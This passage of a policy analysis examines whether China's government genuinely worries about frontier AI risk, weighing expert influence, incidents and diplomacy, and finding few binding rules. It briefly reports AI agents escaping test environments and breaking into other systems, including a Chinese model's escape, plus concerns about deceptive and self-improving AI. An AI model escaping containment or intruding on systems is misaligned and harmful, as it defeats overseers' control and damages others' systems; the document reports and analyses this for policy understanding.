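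Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. President Trump did not want to slow down either, and said the day after Amodei's essay appeared that "whoever wins AI, wins".

China therefore rejected an unequal proposal that had not come from the American government. This is weak evidence of how it would respond to a slowdown that applied equally to both countries. Still, a government very worried about losing control of AI could have welcomed the idea of pacing and objected only to the chip controls, which Guo did not do.

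### Three explanations for the change in language

The explanations below do not exclude each other, but they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What one would expect | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Experts persuaded leaders | Experts raise an idea first, and officials adopt their specific proposals | The term came first from experts, but officials have not adopted red lines |
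| Events alarmed leaders | Warnings follow incidents and concern the same dangers | Warnings about hacking grew after spring 2026, but others came earlier |
| Safety language serves diplomacy and domestic control | Leaders warn foreigners more than officials at home, and strict rules concern politics | Political content has the strictest rules, but leaders also warn audiences at home |

Research from the Carnegie Endowment gives the best support for the view that experts influenced the government. Singer and colleagues showed how a small group of scientists and former officials got CnAISDA founded. TC260's later frameworks also cover many of the dangers the scientists raised in Beijing in 2024, including deception and AI that improves itself. But the scientists said no AI system should do these things, whereas TC260 takes the much weaker position that companies should manage them as risks.

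The best argument against the idea that experts have changed policy comes from Geopolitechs, which writes in its account of the 2025 framework that many academic discussions of AI governance "seem to have limited influence on actual policymaking". Lu Chuanying's case supports this. In February 2025 Lu, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, argued in a Party-run journal that existential risks from AI belonged on the national security agenda. He also wanted an institution to coordinate safety work between government, industry and researchers. CnAISDA was launched six days later, but it had no power to coordinate companies. Martin's account of the security minister's list a year and a half later includes no existential risk.

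In *Technological trade-offs*, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie says it is difficult to know whether the elite fears the technology or the public's growing anxiety about it. A state think tank found that 59 per cent of workers worried in 2025 that AI might replace their jobs, up from 49 per cent a year earlier. Leaders who wanted to calm such fears might promise to keep AI under control even if Yao's and Zeng's work had not influenced them.

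**Events.** The timing in 2026 fits well with the explanation that events prompted the government to act. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* links Mythos to AI safety's sudden return to the US–China agenda in May. In September Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, though he did not claim that anyone had used them against China. Few other official texts name the models that caused concern.

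China's own models probably mattered too. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in the DigiChina forum that officials saw the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while Chinese developers lagged, and began to take it more seriously as those developers approached the frontier. By autumn, incidents had involved Chinese models as well as American ones. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes how agents that escaped from test environments and broke into other systems had intensified the debate. A case like Kimi K3's escape means that a Chinese company has to explain a loss of control that has already happened, rather than a theoretical one involving future machines.

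Mythos cannot explain everything, however, because the Politburo called for early warnings a year before it. TC260's principle on loss of control and Xi's January remarks also came before it. Events may have made leaders more willing to act on ideas that experts had already prepared.

MIRI presents its collection of statements by senior Chinese figures, made over several years, as evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI risk. But officials addressed nearly all of theirs to foreigners, in Davos, at the United Nations or at a conference with foreign guests. The government would make the same statements if it used AI safety mainly to improve its image abroad.

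Texts written for Chinese officials are the better evidence against this sceptical reading. After the Party's Third Plenum called for oversight of AI *anquan* in July 2024, its official study materials told readers to emphasise prevention and minimise risks. Xi was one of the editors, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Officials study such materials to learn what the leadership expects from them, so a message meant only for foreigners is unlikely to appear there.

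McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, is the most skeptical about diplomacy. He led American policy on Chinese AI in the Biden White House and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He thinks the Chinese government fears falling further behind the United States more than it fears dangerous models, and that it uses safety talks to seek access to technology. His evidence includes China's complaints at the 2024 talks about chip controls. A specialist quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) likewise thought that China attended those talks mainly to gather information.

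One reply is that China sent the wrong people, since its foreign ministry has few technical experts. The Axios specialist suggested checking whether technical experts attend the new talks, which is a fair test of this. Outsiders cannot check yet because no list of attendees is public.

McGuire also argues that China will not accept real limits on its AI while it hopes to catch up. Nothing the American and Chinese governments have agreed since contradicts him. He concedes that a frightening event could change this, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did for the United States and the Soviet Union. Within nine months of that crisis, the two countries had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September resembles the hotline, but the United States and China have agreed on nothing like the test ban.

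Alex Colville of the China Media Project is similarly sceptical about policy inside China. He argues that political control comes first in the Party's idea of AI safety, and that Western researchers who see agreement are partly imagining it. His best evidence is how precise the rules on content are. The generative AI standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the safety commitments in 2024 contributed to that standard.

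Colville's description of the regulator's interests is now somewhat out of date. He wrote in 2025, before the CAC raised loss of control and biological risks, a warning that Concordia AI made the headline of its briefing on 10 September 2026. A government can also care about both political rumours and runaway agents. His point about priorities is harder to answer, because the detailed requirements still mostly concern the content of a model's output.

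### Has concern led to binding rules?

A rule that could delay a leading Chinese model would be the best evidence of real concern about AI risk, because it would require the government to sacrifice more than a speech does. The rule would need to name a dangerous ability, require a test for it, and specify what a developer must do if the model fails.

China has published no rule of this kind. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists TC260's *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, from May 2026, as non-mandatory guidance, and the committee's yearly framework has no legal force either. The revised Cybersecurity Law has an article on AI, but according to AI Safety in China, the article created no new duties for developers. Lu of Eurasia Group describes the requirements on foundation models as "modest".

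The Chinese government can regulate AI quickly. In December 2025 the CAC published a draft regulation on AI companions and similar services that imitate people. It issued the final version with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, and the regulation took effect on 15 July. AI Safety in China found that officials had softened several provisions but strengthened the protection of children. The draft became binding law in about seven months, so slow procedure is not a good explanation for the lack of a rule on frontier models. Officials may not want such a rule yet, and they may also find it harder to write, since they can check a user's age more easily than a model's ability to deceive.

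A group of scholars led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the third version of its model AI law in March 2025, with a licensing system for high-risk uses. The group also proposed protection for employees who report serious dangers or deliberately distorted safety assessments. The government has not adopted the draft, though Xi's call in Shanghai for new laws may improve its chances.

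The export controls that China drafted in October 2026 come closest to a binding rule on a frontier risk, because they cover AI technology for writing malware and finding security flaws. These abilities made Mythos alarming, so the draft fits the idea that events moved the government. But it would restrict only exports, leaving companies free to build and sell the same technology in China. In July, when the controls were only a rumour, Arcesati warned that they might reflect a fear of losing valuable technology rather than a concern about safety. In late October, Concordia AI judged that the new controls would not end the release of open models. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) had earlier concluded from Xi's Shanghai speech that China was not about to give up open source.

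The biggest change may be in the CAC's pre-release tests, which outsiders cannot see. If these tests now cover cyberattacks and agents, as Sheehan's account suggests, and officials can refuse to register a model that does badly, developers already face a binding limit, whatever the published rules contain. But the CAC does not publish the results, and there is no public record of it telling a company to hold back a model because the model was too good at hacking.
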